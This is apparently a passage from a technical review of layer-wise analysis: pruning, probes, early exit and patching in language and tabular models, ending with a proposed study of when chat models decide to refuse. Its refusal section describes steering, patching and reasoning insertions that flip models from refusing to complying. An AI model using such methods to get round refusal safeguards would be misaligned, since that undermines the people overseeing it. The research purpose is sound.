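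Testing every combination of layers is impossible in practice, since 32 layers form 496 pairs and over four billion possible sets. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, instead removed the layer whose absence did the least harm, tested all the remaining layers again, and repeated this. After retraining, the method often beat simpler ways of choosing layers for a Qwen model, but had no consistent advantage for Llama or Mistral.

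However, if the claim is that a network has computed its answer by layer 20, the most relevant set to remove is all the layers after 20. Skipping all of them is the same experiment as early exit through the native head. Removing those layers one at a time cannot replace that experiment, even if every single removal is harmless.

### Half the layers, and hardly any loss

The best-known evidence that some layers are dispensable comes from pruning, which means permanently removing layers to make a model smaller. Gromov and colleagues looked for blocks of layers whose output pointed in nearly the same direction as their input. They deleted the block with the smallest angle between the two, then usually retrained the model briefly, which they call healing.

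As more layers were removed, accuracy on MMLU's four-option questions stayed nearly level, then fell suddenly to about 25%, the rate for guessing. The fall came after 45–55% of the layers were removed in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in Qwen models. Results on yes-or-no questions were similar.

The first layers removed may have contributed to the answer even if accuracy stays level before suddenly falling. Suppose the right answer starts 1.2 behind and five layers each add 0.5, so that it wins by 1.3. It still wins by 0.8 without one of them and by 0.3 without two, but it loses by 0.2 without three, so accuracy falls only when the third layer is removed. Gromov and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because after healing, the models' error in predicting ordinary text rose steadily with every layer removed.

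Removing any number of layers from Llama-2-70B lowered its accuracy on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible of four endings to a short passage. Gromov and colleagues suggest that deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge.

They also considered whether pruning hurts whenever a model has to write many tokens before it answers. If removing a layer made 1% of tokens wrong, and any wrong token ruined the solution, a 100-token solution would avoid error only 37% of the time. To test this, they had the model write out its reasoning on MMLU before answering, and accuracy again stayed level at first. They took this as evidence against the explanation. But the unpruned model scored only about 43% this way, compared with 69% when it answered directly. Since the written reasoning wasn't helping, the test is weak evidence about tasks where the answer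 depends on it.

### The same layers under another measure

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, showed that the scoring method can change which layers seem to matter on the same questions. They removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested both models on MMLU. When they compared the probabilities the models gave to the possible answers, only the first few layers seemed to matter. When the models had to write their answers, removing a middle or deep layer also lowered scores substantially.

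On GSM8K, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 from Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Layer 35 is the model's last, so removing it can disrupt only the native head, which was trained on that layer's output. Some of the drop from removing layer 35 may therefore come from a mismatch between the head and its new input. In their simplest method, Gromov and colleagues always kept the last layer because hidden states usually change a lot there.

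Song and colleagues also found that removing a single middle or late layer from Llama-3.1-8B barely changed its HellaSwag score, whereas removing an early layer lowered the score by up to 30 points. This seems to conflict with the immediate losses in Llama-2-70B. The models differ, but removing whole blocks may also have revealed contributions that don't show up when only one layer is removed.

Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers from Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Removing certain layers sharply reduced accuracy on GSM8K and on a test of writing short programs, and the depth of those layers differed between models. Summaries of news articles were mostly unaffected.

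They also examined the pruned models' errors. One model set up a word problem correctly, then calculated 32 × 6 as 364. To check whether such mistakes occur only because errors accumulate over a long solution, they gave Llama 200 problems such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and scored only the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle still lowered accuracy substantially, so accumulated errors cannot be the whole explanation. In Qwen, removing layer 23 produced many programs with unmatched brackets.

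An ablation can also change a model's behaviour without changing its score. When Shrestha and colleagues removed layer 24 from Mistral, the model gave valid answers but then kept rambling. Its repetition rose sharply without a matching drop in its task scores.

The multiple-choice and generation results are compatible with those of Csordás and colleagues. If late layers mostly refine the probabilities for the next token, a test that compares only four options can fail to detect much of that refinement, while generating a written solution depends on it at every token.

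### How much of the loss was damage?

Retraining can help distinguish lost computation from a mismatch between the remaining layers. Gromov and colleagues deleted the deepest layers of Llama-2-70B, except the last. Without retraining, MMLU accuracy quickly fell towards the level of guessing. After a little retraining on general web text, it was almost as high as with their more careful choice of layers. Such brief training is unlikely to have taught the model the answers to exam questions, so most of the initial drop probably came from a mismatch where they had joined the remaining layers.

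Maths problems give a different result. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained all the remaining weights on GSM8K solutions that the original models had written:

| GSM8K accuracy | Full model | After removal | Best after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |

Llama lost 78 points and regained 51 of them. The remaining layers may have learned new ways to do what the missing ones did, so not all 51 points can be counted as repaired damage. The points Llama didn't regain don't necessarily reflect computation that only the missing layers could perform, since longer training might have recovered more. Mistral reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% for the full model.

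Much longer training has not closed the gap in the one public model that Shrestha and colleagues could test. Its developers removed half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which reduced its accuracy on simple arithmetic problems from 58% to 13%, and then retrained it on about 94 billion tokens. Shrestha and colleagues trained it somewhat further, but it still did not recover its original accuracy. They treat this result as only suggestive because the model had lost twice as large a share of its layers as the models in the table and its training data were different.

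## What happens when all the tests are run on the same models?

The tests give conflicting results, sometimes for the same network. Tabular foundation models show this clearly because researchers have measured class separation in their hidden states, trained probes on those states, read them with native and refitted heads, and removed or altered layers. Most of the conflicts disappear once we specify what reads the hidden states and how many layers change at once. A few seem to come from how researchers ran the tests.

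A tabular foundation model is a transformer that classifies the rows of a table. It takes labelled example rows, such as patients with and without a disease, and unlabelled query rows. Attention lets each query row use information from the example rows, and the native head gives a probability for each class. The model has already learned a general way to predict from examples by training mostly on artificial tables, so its weights stay the same for every table.

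These models are small (TabPFNv2 has about 7 million parameters), so researchers can repeat a test on hundreds of tables. They also make their predictions in a single pass, so their layers contain the whole computation.

### Six tests on six models

*Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) tested three versions of TabPFN, two of LimiX and one of TabICL on 49 two-class tables. It first measured how much more similar two rows' hidden states are when the rows share a class. This gap grew with depth in all six models, with some fluctuations. In LimiX-2M it was already large in the early layers, and in TabPFNv2 it jumped at layer 5.

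Balef and colleagues then trained linear probes on query rows only, because an example row's hidden state contains its own label. Probes trained on early layers worked better on later layers than probes trained on later layers did on earlier ones. They conclude that each layer preserves earlier information and adds new features. Some preservation is expected in any network with a residual stream, because each layer adds its output to the existing hidden state.

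For each layer, Balef and colleagues further trained a copy of the native head on artificial tables. These refitted heads performed well from early layers on, while the native head, applied to the same layers, improved later and often suddenly. In TabPFNv2 and TabPFN-2.5, the native head kept improving after the refitted heads had levelled off, so some later layers were probably converting the answer into a format the native head could use.

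Skipping an early layer usually did the most harm, and skipping a middle or late one did little. TabICL and LimiX-2M were less affected by the loss of early layers, probably because both process the table extensively before the first of these layers. Swapping layers was generally harmful.

The main measure in these experiments was ROC-AUC, the chance that a random member of one class gets a higher score than a random member of the other. ROC-AUC can stay the same when the network's answers change. For example, a network might answer "class 1" whenever a score is positive. It gives scores of 1 and 2 to two members of class 1, and −2 and −1 to two members of class 0. If skipping a layer lowers every score by 3, the network answers "class 0" every time, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. ROC-AUC stays at 100% because the order of the scores hasn't changed. A small loss of ROC-AUC doesn't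 show that the frozen network would give the same answers without the layer.

Balef and colleagues tested for self-repair by skipping one layer and reading each later layer with its refitted head. Performance often dropped just after the skipped layer and then recovered, most clearly in TabPFNv2. It did not recover when they skipped the first layer. The recovery shows that later layers can make up for the loss, but it could reflect simple redundancy rather than self-repair.

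### One layer, six times

Balef and colleagues suspected that many layers repeat similar work, so they trained three small models from scratch. One had six layers and one had a single layer. The third also had a single layer but ran it up to six times, feeding its output back in:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F(h_l)$$

An ordinary six-layer model uses a different function $F_l$ at each step, while the looped model uses the same $F$ throughout. The one-layer model did clearly worse than the others. The looped model performed almost identically to the six-layer one, with about 20% as many parameters.

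One set of weights was enough at this scale, but only when applied more than once. Because the looped model performs as much computation as the six-layer model, the result is poor support for the idea that later steps add little. It does support the claim that the steps can be alike if training requires them to be.

A network trained without this requirement may not tolerate such a change. In *When Does Depth Help?*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) took one layer from the frozen TabPFN-3, a newer model with 24 layers in its main stack, and ran it repeatedly in place of the stack. Accuracy on ten tables fell by an average of 8.8 percentage points, with results ranging from a gain of 1.9 points to a loss of 31.2.

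They also reordered the layers, keeping all 24. Average accuracy over 60 tables fell from 80.6% to 65.0% when they shuffled the layers and to 68.2% when they reversed them. The trained layers are evidently not interchangeable. But reordering gives each layer inputs unlike those it received in training, so the drop in accuracy doesn't measure how much any particular layer contributes.

### Right answers without clear clusters

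Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared several ways of reading a model's answer on 49 tables, some with as many as ten classes. Two models with similar accuracy gave very different results:

| Reader | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Native head | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| Nearest class centre | 52.3% | 85.4% |
| Five nearest neighbours | 54.7% | 85.6% |
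| Refitted linear head | 61.7% | 85.9% |
| Vote by attention weights | 80.4% | 47.0% |

In TabICLv2, the final hidden states form clusters, and a simple rule can classify from them almost as accurately as the native head. In TabPFNv2, the same rule is barely more accurate than always choosing the most common class (49.8%), even though the model itself is usually right.

Biloš and colleagues found that a vote among the example rows reproduces most of TabPFNv2's answers. At layer 9 of 12 (counting from 0), each query row's attention concentrates on a few example rows. The vote adds up the attention given to each class, averaged over the layer's $H = 6$ attention heads:

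$$\hat{p}(c) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\;\sum_{i\,:\,y_i = c} \alpha_i^{(h)}$$

Here $\alpha_i^{(h)}$ is the weight that head $h$ puts on example row $i$, and $y_i$ is that row's label. If a head puts weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on rows of classes A, B and A, it contributes 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B. The vote's probabilities have a correlation of 0.89 with the model's, but the match is weaker on tables with many classes. Biloš and colleagues present the vote as a description of the model's behaviour, not a full account of its computation.

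The low scores for the other readers should be interpreted cautiously because Biloš and colleagues fitted these readers on example rows and tested them on query rows. An example row's hidden state contains the label that the table supplied, so a reader can learn to find that label and then fail on query rows, which have none. Their layer-by-layer probes show signs of this problem. At layers 0 to 2 of TabPFNv2, the probes were right 29–32% of the time, far below the 49.8% for always naming the most common class.

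The native head, a small perceptron that reads the query row's last hidden state, is right 85.4% of the time, so that state does contain information about the class. Biloš and colleagues trained a new perceptron on the example rows that reached only 59.8% on 42 of the tables, but its failure can't mean that the information is missing.

The same problem may explain why studies disagree about when TabPFNv2's answer becomes readable. Biloš and colleagues' probe jumped from 46.7% at layer 8 to 78.0% at layer 9. But Balef and colleagues' refitted heads, which read query rows, already did well in early layers, and *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* reported a readable answer at layer 5. Perhaps attention at layer 9 copies labels from example rows into query rows, making the two kinds of hidden state more alike. The jump would then reflect a change in the answer's format rather than its first appearance.

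### Does TabPFNv2 need layer 9?

To test the vote, Biloš and colleagues made every query row attend equally to all the example rows at layer 9. Accuracy fell from 87.4% to 48.8%, about what one would expect if the vote decides the answer, because an equal vote always favours the most common class.

The drop alone doesn't show that layer 9 is special, though, because Biloš and colleagues also report that disabling the perceptron in any one layer lowers accuracy to about the same level. And if layer 9 follows the general pattern that Balef and colleagues found, skipping the whole layer should reduce performance only slightly.

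A skipped layer adds nothing, whereas a layer forced to attend uniformly adds the same mixture of labels to every query row. The attention weights at layers 10 and 11 predict the model's answers well, so those layers may be able to supply the vote when layer 9 adds nothing, but not when it adds a misleading one. Part of the conflict could also come from comparing accuracy with ROC-AUC. Applying both interventions to layer 9 on the same tables and reporting both measures would resolve much of the conflict.

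Biloš and colleagues also tested whether disabling layer 9's perceptron removed information or only changed its format. With the perceptron disabled, the score of a probe trained on the intact model fell from 78.0% to 45.1%. A probe retrained after the change lost only 6.3 points in a test on 11 tables, so most of the information that the first probe could no longer read was probably still there in another form.

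### Twelve layers, none necessary alone

TabICLv2 first compresses each table row into one vector, then passes the vectors through a main stack of 12 layers, which contains about 95% of the parameters. Biloš and colleagues' linear probe reached 81.2% on the vectors entering this stack, compared with 86.4% for the full model. They suggest a much lighter stack could achieve most of the model's performance.

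Some of that early readability comes from the table itself. Classifying each query row by its five nearest neighbours in the raw table gives 77.2%. The same method gives 82.4% on the hidden states after the first layer of the main stack and 85.6% after the last. With this method, the compression stage and the first layer together add about 5 points, and the other 11 layers add about 3.

No single layer of the main stack seems to be necessary. Disabling any one cost less than 3 points, and forcing uniform attention in two neighbouring layers cost at most 3.9 on average. Larger groups did more harm:

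| Layers with uniform attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.2% |
| First six | 78.9% |
| Last six | 73.7% |
| All twelve | 57.2% |

The twelve layers form six separate pairs. The losses from altering each pair alone add up to 10 points, but altering all six together causes a loss of 29 points. Tests of single layers or pairs therefore greatly understate the effect of altering the whole stack.

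It is less clear how much of the 29-point loss reflects a need for the stack. If the altered layers had passed the incoming vectors through unchanged, a refitted linear head could still have reached about 81%, which is 24 points above the altered model's score. Most of the loss therefore can't come from losing class information that only the main stack could provide. The altered layers may have scrambled information that was already readable, or left it in a form that the native head couldn't read.

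The frozen network may still need the stack to prepare the vectors for its native head, which could account for some of those 24 points. Refitting a linear head on the final states under uniform attention would show how much information the states still contain. Skipping all twelve layers and applying the native head would show whether the frozen network works without them.

Biloš and colleagues ran the first kind of control on a different part of TabICLv2, the last component of its column-embedding network, which helps compress the rows. Disabling it lowered the model's accuracy to 58.3%. The original probe then scored 55.5% on the vectors entering the main stack, but a retrained probe scored 75.2%, so the vectors still contained much of the class information.

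At the last layer, the order reversed, with the original probe scoring 70.4% and the retrained one 60.2%. Biloš and colleagues infer that the class was no longer linearly organised there. But the original probe is linear, so at least 70.4% of the answers were still linearly readable. The retrained probe may have done worse because of the mismatch between example and query rows.

Their activation patching adds little to this. They shuffled the example labels, which lowered TabPFNv2's accuracy to 49.7%, then copied in hidden states from a normal run. Copying them at layer 0, 5 or 9 fully restored accuracy. That result is guaranteed if the copy includes the hidden states of all the rows, just as it is when every token is copied in the object-counting network.

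### Answers that settle early

Gong and colleagues followed individual predictions through TabPFN-3 on 272 tables. Its native head compares a query row's hidden state with those of the example rows and averages their labels, so it can read any layer of the main stack. If $\hat{y}_i^{(l)}$ is the class it predicts for row $i$ at layer $l$, the stabilization depth is

$$s_i = \min\{\, l : \hat{y}_i^{(k)} = \hat{y}_i^{(23)} \text{ for all } k \ge l \,\}.$$

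For 72.2% of the 105,801 query rows, the prediction had reached its final class by layer 9 and changed at most once across all layers. Another 15.8% also had their final class at layer 9 but changed more than once. Exiting at layer 9 would therefore have matched the full model's prediction on about 88% of rows. The share of rows whose prediction stayed the same after layer 9 is between 72.2% and 88%, because some rows in the second group may have made all their changes by then.

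Class imbalance may explain some of this agreement, since a model can name the most common class at every layer without much computation. Gong and colleagues found that harder tables stabilized later, with a rank correlation of 0.69, but the correlation fell to 0.36 when they measured difficulty relative to always naming the most common class.

The hidden states kept changing after the predictions had settled. Gong and colleagues examined the early-settling rows in the 60 tables where such rows were most common. At layer 9, an average of 22.8 principal components accounted for 90% of the variance. The average rose to 28.0 at layer 20 and fell to 13.3 at layer 23. The hidden states made 44% of their total movement in the last six steps between layers, which were 26% of all steps.

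Movement alone doesn't show that the later layers were useful. Better evidence comes from the accuracy and log loss of the native and refitted heads on 72 tables. Log loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the head gives to the correct class, so lower is better.

| Layer | Native accuracy | Refitted accuracy | Native log loss | Refitted log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 82.2% | 0.490 | 0.459 |
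| 9 | 84.8% | 84.2% | 0.402 | 0.414 |
| 17 | 85.9% | 84.7% | 0.396 | 0.421 |
| 23 | 87.4% | 85.6% | 0.284 | 0.466 |

With refitted heads, accuracy rises by 3.4 points from layer 2 to layer 23 (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 4.8), so a mismatch with the native head can't explain the whole benefit of depth. But only 1.4 of those points come after layer 9. The native head gains more, and much of its improvement in log loss comes after layer 17, so the late layers evidently improve its probabilities even where the predicted class stays the same.

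The hidden states can contain more information than the refitted heads recover. At the last layer, the refitted heads are less accurate than the native head. Gong and colleagues trained each refitted head on only half of a table's query rows, while the native head can use all the example rows.

### Which rows benefit from depth?

Gong and colleagues measured how ambiguous each row is by dividing its distance to the nearest row of another class by its distance to the nearest row of its own class. They calculated these distances from the table's original columns, not from hidden states. The median ratio was 1.52 for rows that settled early and 0.81 for rows that switched class repeatedly.

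The most ambiguous rows gained the most accuracy between layers 9 and 23, although the later layers corrected a smaller share of their errors:

| Rows | Correct at layer 9 and still correct at the end | Wrong at layer 9 but correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Most ambiguous | 83.2% | 30.4% |
| Clearest | 95.9% | 50.2% |

A hypothetical example shows how this is possible. Suppose layer 9 is right on 55 of 100 ambiguous rows, and the later layers correct about 14 of the 45 errors but introduce about 9 new ones, a net gain of 4 or 5 correct answers. Suppose also that layer 9 is right on 92 of 100 clear rows, and the later layers correct about 4 errors and introduce about 4 new ones, so accuracy hardly changes. An average over all rows hides both the larger gain on ambiguous rows and the new errors.

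Truncation results are consistent with this. When Gong and colleagues stopped the model at layer 13, accuracy fell more on tables whose predictions stabilized in later layers (rank correlation 0.55). Part of this relationship follows from the definition, because a table whose predictions have all stabilized by layer 13 cannot lose accuracy when the model stops there. Still, across 60 tables, running the model from layer 13 to the end raised accuracy on 54, lowered it on 3, and improved log loss on 58.

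### What do layer-by-layer plots add?

Cai, Liu and colleagues published PCA plots of several tabular models in *Thinking in Depth* (October 2026). They fitted the axes once, on the final hidden states, and used them for every layer. They also fitted a linear classifier to the final states and applied it unchanged to earlier ones. To avoid the mismatch between example and query rows, they held out groups of example rows and ran them through the model as unlabelled queries.

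The colours show how each query row's margin changed from the previous layer. The margin is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class minus the highest probability it gives to any other. In the TabICLv2 plots, the margins change little until the late layers. Across 38 tables, the final third of the network accounted for 84.4% of the total change in margin in TabICLv2, compared with 51.5% in TabPFN-3.

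This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that TabICLv2's classes are readable before the main stack, because axes and a classifier fitted to the last layer can miss information that lies along other directions in earlier layers. In the earlier example of a layer that swaps two numbers, a head fitted after the swap would read the less reliable number if applied before it. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures what a final-layer classifier can read from a layer, not how much information the layer contains.

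Using the same PCA axes for every layer avoids the false jumps that can appear when PCA is fitted separately at each layer, but fitting those axes only to the last layer favours changes that happen late in the network. To measure movement, Gong and colleagues instead fitted PCA to the hidden states of all layers together, which treats the layers more evenly.

Cai and colleagues also plotted a model they had designed so that later layers could read earlier layers' contributions separately. Its changes were spread much more evenly, with only about 39% in the final third. Yet its final-layer classifier was right 87.5% of the time, almost the same as TabICLv2's 87.3%.

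Clusters can also sharpen long after the class becomes readable, as they do in TabPFN-3. Gong and colleagues compared each query row's similarity to its two nearest class centres on 105 tables with more than two classes. The gap between these similarities grew from 0.147 at layer 20 to 0.247 at layer 23, while the share of rows nearest to the correct centre rose only from 73.9% to 77.0%. A plot of these layers could show the clusters becoming much cleaner even though few rows had moved to the correct one.

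The plots by Cai and colleagues are most useful for following individual rows. Unlike an accuracy curve, they show which predictions improve, which get worse and where. But the timing of these changes depends on the chosen axes and classifier, so it can't establish when the network itself reaches a prediction.

### The verdicts, and language models

The table below gives the conclusion that each result would suggest if it were the only evidence.

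| Model and test | Result | Are the later layers needed? |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, nearest class centre | 52.3%, against 85.4% for the native head | Unclear, since even the last layer scores poorly |
| TabPFNv2, refitted heads | Good performance in early layers | Less so with a new head |
| TabPFNv2, native head | Still improving after refitted heads level off | Yes |
| TabPFNv2, skipping one middle or late layer | Little loss of ROC-AUC | No single one seems essential |
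| TabPFNv2, uniform attention at layer 9 | Accuracy falls to 48.8% | Yes, unless the change itself did the damage |
| TabICLv2, linear probe before the main stack | 81.2%, against 86.4% for the full model | Only for the last few points |
| TabICLv2, disabling one layer | Less than 3 points lost | No single one |
| TabICLv2, uniform attention in all twelve layers | 29 points lost | Yes, but much of the loss may be damage |
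| TabICLv2, plots on final-layer axes | 84.4% of the change in the last third | Apparently, for a final-layer classifier |
| TabPFN-3, stabilization depth | At least 72.2% of predictions settled by layer 9 | Not for the predicted class of most rows |
| TabPFN-3, native log loss | Falls from 0.402 at layer 9 to 0.284 | Yes, for good probabilities |
| Small looped model | One layer run six times matches six layers | The steps are, but separate weights are not |

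The numbers themselves shouldn't be carried over to language models, which score every token in a large vocabulary and can draw on facts learned in training. A tabular model chooses among a few classes and takes its labels from the examples it is given. Balef and colleagues also note that tabular models seem to have more redundancy in their middle layers and to depend less on the last layer than language models do, but they are more sensitive to swapping layers.

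The reasons for the disagreements do apply to language models. In those discussed earlier, the result also depended on the head, how many layers researchers removed and how much damage the removal did. The closest parallel to a tabular model is probably a language model that sees several labelled examples and must reply with one of a few words. The parallel is much weaker when the model writes long answers.

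## What study would justify saying that a network has decided by a given layer?

The study would need to show that the network uses the hidden state at that layer to choose its answer, and that ordinary changes in the later layers no longer affect the choice. For example, a researcher might see that refused and answered requests form separate clusters in a plot of layer 12 of a 32-layer chat model, and claim that the model has decided whether to refuse by that layer.

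Papers that claim a network has decided by a given layer often support the claim with only one type of test. *EmoRSS* (2026) trains a probe at every layer to tell refusal from compliance, and calls the layer with the best score "refusal-sensitive". *For What Reason?* (2026), which studies how a LLaMA model handles words such as "so" and "yet", concludes from activation patching that later layers "merely transmit the decision".

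### Defining the decision

Researchers could define a refusal by the reply's first token, by phrases in the whole reply, or by a judge's label for the whole reply. The first token is convenient because they can compare the scores for refusing and complying openings at every layer. But some replies open with a refusal and then comply.

Searching replies for phrases such as "I cannot" can also miss refusals. When *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) removed one group of refusal features from layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, some refusals changed from "I cannot provide instructions" to warnings that the request was dangerous.

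A judged label fits the claim best, because the claim is about what the model does. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) used GPT-4o to sort replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals. Researchers running the study should decide in advance how to count indirect refusals, and check how often the first-token scores agree with the judge's labels. They should also make the model always choose its top-ranked token. Otherwise it may refuse a request in one run and answer it in the next, even with every layer in place.

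The claim should also cover only models that answer directly. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) inserted opening arguments into the written reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B. Arguments that a request was harmful made the model refuse all 7 harmless requests, and arguments that a request was harmless made it comply with 6 of 10 requests it had been refusing. These are small samples, but those replies had not been decided at any layer at the last prompt token.

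### Choosing the requests

The requests should come in matched pairs, such as one asking for help to embezzle an employer's funds and one asking for help to manage them honestly. The set also needs harmless requests that the model refuses and harmful ones that it answers. Without these, the model would refuse nearly all the harmful requests and answer nearly all the harmless ones, so the clusters could reflect harmfulness instead of refusal.

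A cluster at layer 12 could reflect the type of task rather than refusal, as Maskey and colleagues' results show. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, five kinds of task, including translating alarming sentences and judging their sentiment. In the full space, the hidden states clustered most clearly at layer 12, with a silhouette score of 0.45, but they were grouped by task. Within each task, the separation between refused and answered requests peaked at a later layer, with a score of only 0.17. If all the harmful requests had been rephrasing tasks and all the harmless ones translations, a plot of layer 12 could have seemed to show refusal.

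Borderline requests are especially useful because a small change can reverse the decision. Reblitz-Richardson wrote 36 pairs at a severity where Llama refused 40% to 70% of the time.

### What "decided" has to mean

Saying that a network has "decided" by layer 12 must mean more than that the hidden states of all tokens after that layer determine how the reply begins. The hidden states after layer 1 also determine this, and so does the prompt.

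A more useful definition of "decided by layer 12" is that the network uses the last prompt token's state at that layer to choose between refusing and answering, and would make the same choice if layers 13 to 32 added nothing specific to the request. This definition combines the claims of use and dispensability. The claims of presence and readability are weaker but take less work to test.

| Claim about layer 12 | Test | Control | Result that would refute it |
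|---|---|---|---|
| *Presence*: the state contains information about the decision | Separation in the full space, using matched requests | Shuffled labels and an untrained network | No reader of any kind beats chance, although the same readers detect a planted signal |
| *Readability*: a linear probe can recover the decision | Probe accuracy on new requests | Shuffled labels and a classifier that only counts words | Accuracy stays at chance, with enough data to detect a useful signal |
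| *Use*: the network relies on that information | Patching the refusal direction between matched requests | Random directions with changes of the same size | A complete edit, including any copies, has no more effect than random ones |
| *Dispensability*: the decision doesn't need the later layers | Early exit through the native head | Always giving the most common decision | Decisions differ on more requests than the limit set in advance |

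### The tests, from cheapest to most expensive

To measure separation, the researchers record hidden states at every layer and compute silhouette scores with the states grouped by reply, by harmfulness and by task. This requires no training. A low score doesn't mean the information is absent from the hidden states, but if grouping by task scores higher than grouping by reply, the plot needs a different label.

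Researchers train one probe only on harmful requests and another only on harmless ones, so that harmfulness cannot help either probe predict the reply. If both probes fail at a given layer, applying the network's own output head there will probably fail too, since that head is nearly linear.

A probe's failure is informative only if the probe could have detected the signal had it been there. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, tried to read a drone's radial velocity from video features. Their best overall correlation was 0.08, but with 22 flight programs, the test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more. When they planted artificial signals of known strength, the probe found those planted among the features it read but missed those planted before the data were compressed, even at a correlation of 0.79. Researchers could run the same check in the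 refusal study by planting a signal in the layer-12 states.

*Patching.* The researchers copy the refusal component between matched requests at layer 12, then measure both the first-token scores and the judged reply. They use a second probe to check that the edit changed the refusal information without changing the harmfulness information. The two properties should be independent in the second probe's training data, as Canby and colleagues arranged for the grammatical number of two nouns. Otherwise the probe may confuse one property with the other.

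In the early-exit test, the researchers read layer 12 with the native head and a refitted linear head. For the native head, they compare the scores of refusing and complying openings, because a network cut off at layer 12 would probably not write a reply that anyone could judge. They should also record how often an unrelated token outranks both kinds of opening.

*Joint removal.* Skipping layers 13 to 32 together would only repeat the native exit, so the researchers replace each layer's output with its average at the same token position. The native head then computes

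$$\text{scores} = W\,\mathrm{Norm}\left(h_{12} + \bar\Delta_{13} + \dots + \bar\Delta_{32}\right),$$

where each $\bar\Delta$ is an average over equal numbers of refused and answered requests. The averages add the same vector to every request. If this version matches the full network but the native exit doesn't, the decision needed a constant shift and nothing specific to the request from the later layers.

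*New data.* Finally, the researchers keep the layer, heads, directions and limits unchanged and repeat the tests on requests from other sources. When Wang and colleagues did this with probes for malicious requests, accuracy, which had been over 98%, fell by 15 to 99 percentage points. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) applies a similar check to early exit and layer removal in a small classifier, counting changed decisions separately for familiar and unfamiliar kinds of input.

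### Changes after layer 12

Suppose researchers halve the output of an attention component in layer 30, and the model refuses a request it would otherwise have answered. The layer-12 states were identical in both runs when the reply began, yet a modest change to a later layer reversed the outcome. This is evidence against the claim that the network had decided by layer 12.

But some changes at later layers would reverse even a settled decision. Replacing the last token's whole state after layer 30 with the state from a refused request overwrites the result, whichever layer computed it. Researchers would learn more by weakening what later layers add, or by changing the evidence for the decision without changing the decision itself.

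Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, which suggests a more precise test. If the model has decided whether to refuse by layer 12, patching the refusal direction there should change the reply, while patching the harmfulness direction at the same layer, including at the request's own tokens, should have no effect on it.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* shows how two such tests can disagree. The study took harmful requests that a 19-layer model had answered and pushed the hidden states along the harmfulness direction at every generated token. The model then refused 93% of these requests with the push at layer 8, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. The paper takes the decline as consistent with the decision "committing" around layers 11 and 12. But halving the output of the last layer's attention made the model refuse 54% of such requests and did little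 damage to its predictions of ordinary text. Most of the effect of harmfulness may have occurred by layer 12, but many replies still depended on the last layer.

Reblitz-Richardson's patches give a similarly mixed result for Llama-3.1-8B. Removing harmful content from the last prompt tokens' states weakened an internal refusal signal at layers 8, 12 and 14, but had no clear effect at layer 16. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that Llama commits before layer 16. However, adding harmful content at layer 16 still strengthened the signal, so the commitment seems to hold only against removing harmful content. These results would not support the claim that Llama has decided by layer 12, because removal still weakened the signal at layers 12 and 14.

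### How large may a push be?

At every layer, some change to the hidden states will flip the decision, whatever the network computes there. For example, if a model refuses one request and answers another of equal length, we can subtract the refused request's hidden states after layer $l$ from the answered request's. Adding this difference to the refused request's states at every token turns them into the answered request's states, so the model must begin its reply as it did for the answered request. This works at layer 1 and at layer 32, so a flip is evidence about a particular layer only if the change is specific and realistic in size.

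*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) sets the size from the model's own variation. For a direction $v$ of length 1, it measures

$$\sigma_l = \mathrm{sd}(v \cdot h_l)$$

at each layer and adds $\alpha\sigma_l v$, where $\alpha$ is the number of standard deviations. This matters because the differences between groups varied in length by a factor of more than 100 across layers.

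Suppose answered requests average −3 along the refusal direction, refused requests average +3, and each group has a standard deviation of 1. With equal numbers of both, the overall standard deviation is about 3.2. Adding 6 to an answered request's value, just under two overall standard deviations, makes it typical of refused requests. Adding 30 puts it far outside both groups.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common interventions produce hidden states outside the natural range. This can be harmless, but it can also activate normally dormant pathways. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) limits the problem by rotating a hidden state towards a direction without changing its length. For control directions, it uses differences between randomly paired hidden states, which are realistic but have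 no particular meaning.

Even pushes of equal length can have very different effects at different layers. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) moved disturbed hidden states back towards their undisturbed values at six layers of a language model. The average improvement in the answer's margin rose from 0.023 at layer 40 to 0.465 at layer 54, then fell to 0.417 at layer 56. A peak like this shows where the network is most sensitive to the push, which need not be where it decides.

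### Is the early exit close enough?

Suppose the researchers test 1,000 requests for which they know whether the model should refuse. The full network is right and the early exit wrong on 40 of them, and the reverse is true on 34. The full network is therefore 0.6 percentage points more accurate. Since both versions received the same requests, the standard error depends on the cases where only one was right:

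$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{40 + 34 - (40 - 34)^2/1000}}{1000} \approx 0.0086$$

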